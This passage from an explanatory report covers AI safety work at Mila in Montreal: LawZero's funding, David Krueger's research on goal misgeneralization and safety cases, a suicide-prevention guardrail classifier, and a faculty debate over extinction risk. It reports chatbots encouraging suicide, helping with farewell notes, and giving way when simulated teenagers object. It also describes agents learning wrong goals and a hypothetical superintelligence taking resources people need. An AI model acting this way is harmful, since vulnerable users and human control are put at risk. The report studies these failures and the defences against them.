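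The money will help pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada. Hypertec and 5C, which are also Mila's partners in the planned LaSalle campus, will provide the data centres. If LawZero receives the full C$300 million, it will get more than five times Mila's total revenue for 2024–25, although the commitment will presumably cover several years.

At its launch, LawZero said that its non-profit status would protect it from market and government pressure. It still has no shareholders, but two governments are now by far its largest known backers, and they want more from it than safety research. Solomon, the AI minister, justified the investment partly as a way to strengthen Canada's "sovereign AI capacity".

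## What safety and governance work does Mila itself do?

Professors at Mila choose their own research, so the institute's academic work on AI safety depends on which professors are interested in it. Mila's staff build safety tools and run policy programmes.

David Krueger, a professor at the Université de Montréal and a core member of Mila, was worried about human extinction from AI about a decade before Bengio turned to the subject. Krueger told the House of Commons ethics committee that he learned about deep learning in 2012 from the online lectures of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field. He thought deep learning might produce superintelligent AI, meaning systems much smarter than people in all areas, within a few decades. He went to study under Bengio, hoping that the experts had good reasons not to worry, but found that nobody was really thinking about the danger and that researchers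 feared for their careers if they discussed it. Bengio later admitted that he had avoided the subject, which fits Krueger's account.

Krueger trained in Montreal from 2013 to 2021 and later taught at Cambridge, according to *David Krueger*, his profile at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. In 2023 he was a research director on the founding team of Britain's AI safety institute. The same year he initiated a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio, Hinton and hundreds of other AI researchers signed it. Krueger returned to Montreal in 2024 and became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair in 2025.

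In November 2025 Krueger announced Evitable, a campaign group that aims to organise the public to end the race to superintelligence, initially through media appearances, accessible explanations and training for other campaigners. In *AI is not inevitable* (2025), he argued that nobody knows how fast AI will advance, so it is unreasonable to stake everyone's lives on it stalling. He has also lost patience with much of the technical work on safety. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab* quotes him calling many of the methods "silly" and "BS".

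Krueger is on leave from his university post for 2026 and is not accepting new students. Supervisors strongly influence what Mila students study, so his absence probably reduces the institute's research on catastrophic risk.

Some of that research is about how developers could justify claiming that a system is safe. Mila's *David Scott Krueger* page lists a paper on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A developer might argue that the system is incapable of causing one, that the controls around it are strong enough to prevent one, or that it is trustworthy despite being capable of harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer might have to defer to credible AI advisers. The first argument is probably the easiest to test, but it weakens as models improve.

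### Training against the wrong goal

Krueger also works on goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns the wrong goal, such as a robot that learns to empty grey containers instead of bins. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied whether a different training objective would prevent it. Krueger was the only one of the seven authors to list Mila as an affiliation.

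Reinforcement learning normally tries to maximise an agent's average return, which is the total reward it collects, with later rewards counting for less. The paper's alternative uses regret:

regret = best achievable return − return obtained

Suppose a mouse trains in 100 mazes, or levels, and scores 1 for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese is in the top-left corner in 99 levels and somewhere else in the last one. This example ignores the discount for later rewards to keep the numbers simple.

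| What the mouse learns | Return in each of the 99 levels | Return in the last level | Average return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |

The wrong goal lowers the mouse's average score by only 0.01. But in the last level, it scored 0 when it could have scored 1, so its regret is 1.

Training rarely finds a perfect agent, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues considered agents that are nearly optimal. If the tolerance is 0.01, training accepts any agent whose average is within 0.01 of the best, including the corner-seeking mouse. They proved that training can accept an agent with the wrong goal whenever the share of levels that expose that goal is no larger than the tolerance, though it might still find the right goal.

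Minimax regret means choosing the agent whose largest regret is as small as possible. With the same tolerance of 0.01, the corner-seeking mouse fails this standard by a wide margin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent meeting the standard will stay within the tolerance of the best possible return after training, however the mix of levels changes. The guarantee covers only levels that training could draw on.

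To approximate this standard, a second program, the adversary, searches for levels where the agent's regret is high and has the agent train on them. If the adversary raises the share of levels with the cheese elsewhere from 1% to 50%, the corner-seeking mouse's average return falls from 0.99 to 0.50, which creates a strong training signal to correct its behaviour.

The researchers tested the idea in three simulated settings on small grids. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, so the mouse might learn to look for dishes. In the third, most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so it made sense to collect every key, but the test levels had 10 keys and only 3 chests. The researchers varied the share of training levels that exposed the wrong goal from 0.001% to 10%, and included 0% and 100% for comparison.

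Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced the wrong goal in the corner and key settings until about 10% of levels exposed it. In the dish setting, 1% was enough. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1% in the corner setting, and some worked at lower shares. The most advanced method worked well in all three settings even at 0.001%. Its adversary could edit levels to create similar ones, and it had the exact best achievable score for each level.

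An algorithm can compute that score for a small maze, but not for most real tasks. A more practical version uses the agent's highest score so far in a level. Suppose the best possible score is 1, but the agent has never scored above 0.3 and still scores 0.3. The estimated regret is then zero, so the adversary ignores a level the agent needs to practise. Such estimates misled the level-editing method in the key setting, where it did worse than ordinary training.

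The approach also assumes that developers can create situations that expose a wrong goal and reward the right behaviour in them. In a maze, they only have to move the cheese, but for an agent that runs part of a business, they might not be able to simulate the important situations or agree on the right action. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable AI to be better at finding situations that expose wrong goals, which would help the method keep up with the systems it trains. That is plausible, but their experiments cover only mazes.

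### The AI Safety Studio

Mila launched its AI Safety Studio on 10 October 2025 with a project to stop chatbots from encouraging or assisting suicide, particularly among young people (Mila, 2025). Mila named the funder as the "Canadian Institute for Safe AI", presumably the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI). The studio also plans to develop tests for long conversations and to study how to align language models with human values.

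Simona Gandrabur, who leads the studio, chose its first subject. She joined Mila in the summer of 2025 and proposed changing the existing research direction, according to BetaKit's *Mila researchers target “AI psychosis” amid concerns about chatbots’ mental health impact*. She worried that months of conversation with a chatbot could reinforce a user's delusions or deepen their distress.

Developers usually try to prevent this by giving the chatbot instructions or training it further on specialised data. These protections tend to weaken over long or intensive use, according to University Affairs' *Mila aims to make chatbots safer*. The studio therefore builds separate filter models, which can check a user's message before it reaches the chatbot or the chatbot's reply before the user sees it. If a filter detects a risk, the system can block the reply, reword it or direct the user to help. LawZero's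 planned guardrail for AI agents also relies on an independent check, but that check has to predict the consequences of an action, which is much harder than classifying a reply.

The studio's first tool came out in beta on 9 July 2026. Mila developed it with ROOST, a non-profit that provides open-source safety software. The tool checks only the chatbot's replies, one at a time, for encouragement of suicide or instructions for it. It is a small, open-source language model that classifies text and can run on an ordinary computer. Developers can combine it with other filters.

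ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail* gives results from two early tests. On 1,200 artificial examples that the developers kept out of training, the tool had an F1 score of 0.99 out of 1. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of harmful replies that the tool catches. On a smaller, handwritten set of indirect and coded cases, recall was about 0.89, so the tool missed roughly one harmful reply in nine. ROOST also reports that the tool caught more cases of suicide assistance than general-purpose filters did.

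These results are promising for such a small model, but artificial examples may be easier to classify than real conversations. Gandrabur told BetaKit that the biggest challenge was getting real data on how conversations become dangerous. False alarms could also be a much larger problem in actual use, because harmful replies are rare. If a hypothetical chatbot produced a million replies, 100 of them harmful, a filter with a recall of 0.89 would catch 89. If the filter also wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless replies, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and more than 99% of its alarms would be wrong. This example shows why the studio planned to measure false positives as well as correct detections in its one-year review.

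A filter that examines one reply at a time also can't take the rest of the conversation into account. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations with users aged 13 to 17. Without special instructions about teenage users, more than 80% of the chatbots had failure rates for diagnosis, medication and substance misuse that rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when a simulated teenager objected to an answer. Many of these failures are also outside the subject that Mila's first filter covers.

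Leading chatbots have become less likely to encourage suicide openly. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reported on an evaluation in which the non-profit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations. Most models were still too willing to help with farewell notes, even when the user was clearly distressed. A filter can miss the risk in a farewell note if it checks the note without the earlier messages. Mila's tool may therefore help smaller developers with weaker safeguards more than leading companies. Mila and ROOST plan later versions that check users' messages and whole conversations.

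As part of the studio's work, Mila also organised a national hackathon in March 2026 with Bell, the computing company Buzz HPC and the helpline Kids Help Phone. Over seven days, 333 participants in 80 teams worked on safeguards for a chatbot that Kids Help Phone was developing, according to Mila's *Building Safer AI for Youth Mental Health*. One team used a language model to simulate users and generate sample conversations. In *Guardrail Design for the Kids Help Phone Virtual Assistant*, Lee, Chassé and colleagues tried to make the helpline's assistant fail. They found five kinds of failure and traced them all to the assistant offering empathy without a structured assessment of risk.

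Mila said it would use the teams' ideas in its continuing work with Kids Help Phone. According to ROOST, the hackathon and consultations with clinicians also showed a need for real data, filters that follow a whole conversation and tools that suggest a safer reply. The hackathon therefore influenced the studio's plans, but it is too early to tell whether it made any young person safer.

### Advising and training policymakers

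Mila's policy work extends beyond chatbots. Its AI Policy Fellowship, whose first cohort began in 2025, connects Mila's researchers with people from universities, industry, government and civil society. One fellow proposed ways for workers to hold AI companies accountable. Another worked with four advisers from Mila to study political persuasion by AI, according to Mila's *AI Policy Fellowship Publications*.

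Helen Hayes, a fellow from McGill's Centre for Media, Technology, and Democracy, argues in her Mila policy brief *Designing Safer AI Chatbots* that Canada's federal privacy law does not treat inferred data as personal information. If a chatbot concluded from a teenager's messages that the teenager was depressed, the law as Hayes reads it would not protect that conclusion, even though it could be more sensitive than anything the teenager had written.

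Hayes also wants companies to build safety into their models and a public body to evaluate chatbots before people use them. McLauchlan (2026) reports in *OpenAI sued by mother of Montréal woman who died by suicide* that by June 2026 the federal government had introduced a bill that would make chatbot providers liable for harm. Liability could give companies a reason to make the changes Hayes proposed. But several lawsuits over suicides had already drawn attention to the problem, so the bill's timing is weak evidence that Mila influenced it.

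Mila also trains people who make or apply policy. It planned to hold its summer school on responsible AI and human rights in Mexico City in May 2026, the first time outside Canada. IVADO (2025) described a five-day programme with the Mexican research centre CINVESTAV that would cover governance, ethics and law. Mila's TRAIL programme teaches responsible AI to professionals and managers. AJung Moon, whose McGill laboratory applies safety engineering to AI and robots, helped shape it. McGill University contrasts AI and robotics with aviation and car manufacturing, which have established methods for testing a whole system before anyone uses it. Moon has also served on the federal government's Advisory Council on AI.

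Mila had a more direct role in the International AI Safety Report. In May 2025 the British government named it the supplier for the 2025/26 edition, under a contract to find and recruit the necessary experts, according to the government's procurement site, Find a Tender (2025).

### The faculty's disagreement over extinction

Krueger told the ethics committee that AI companies are trying to build systems that can do everything people can do, but better. He argued that researchers do not understand how existing systems work, and that tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Companies therefore try to give their systems the right goals and values, but he said they can do this only approximately, and even a small error might lead a superintelligent system to take the resources that people need to survive.

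Krueger expects AI to replace people throughout the economy and in political decisions even if companies keep control at first. He estimated that superintelligent AI was about five years away and called for an international slowdown or pause. He suggested that one way to enforce this would be to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, since only a few suppliers produce the chips.

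Three of his colleagues at Mila had rejected the idea of human extinction by AI in a 2023 essay for the magazine Noema. Blake Richards, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar wrote *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* with Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google. They argued that AI acting on its own could not cause human extinction in any of the ways that extinctions have happened before. They thought comparisons with intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones misunderstood natural selection, and warned that concern about a distant catastrophe could distract people from the harm AI was already doing.

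The argument about evolution is a good answer to a common analogy, but Bengio and Krueger do not rely on that analogy. A system could pursue unintended goals from its training without having evolved to compete with people. No extinction has happened this way before, but that does not rule it out. Richards and colleagues make a stronger point when they ask how such a catastrophe would happen. Krueger's testimony does not adequately support his step from a small error in a system's goals to the loss of resources essential to human survival.

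Mila's AI Safety Studio deals with harm to people who use chatbots today, so concern about extinction has not kept the institute from working on present dangers. Krueger's proposal to get rid of advanced AI chips would be harder to reconcile with the rest of Mila's work, because it would presumably deprive his colleagues of the computers they need for much of their research.
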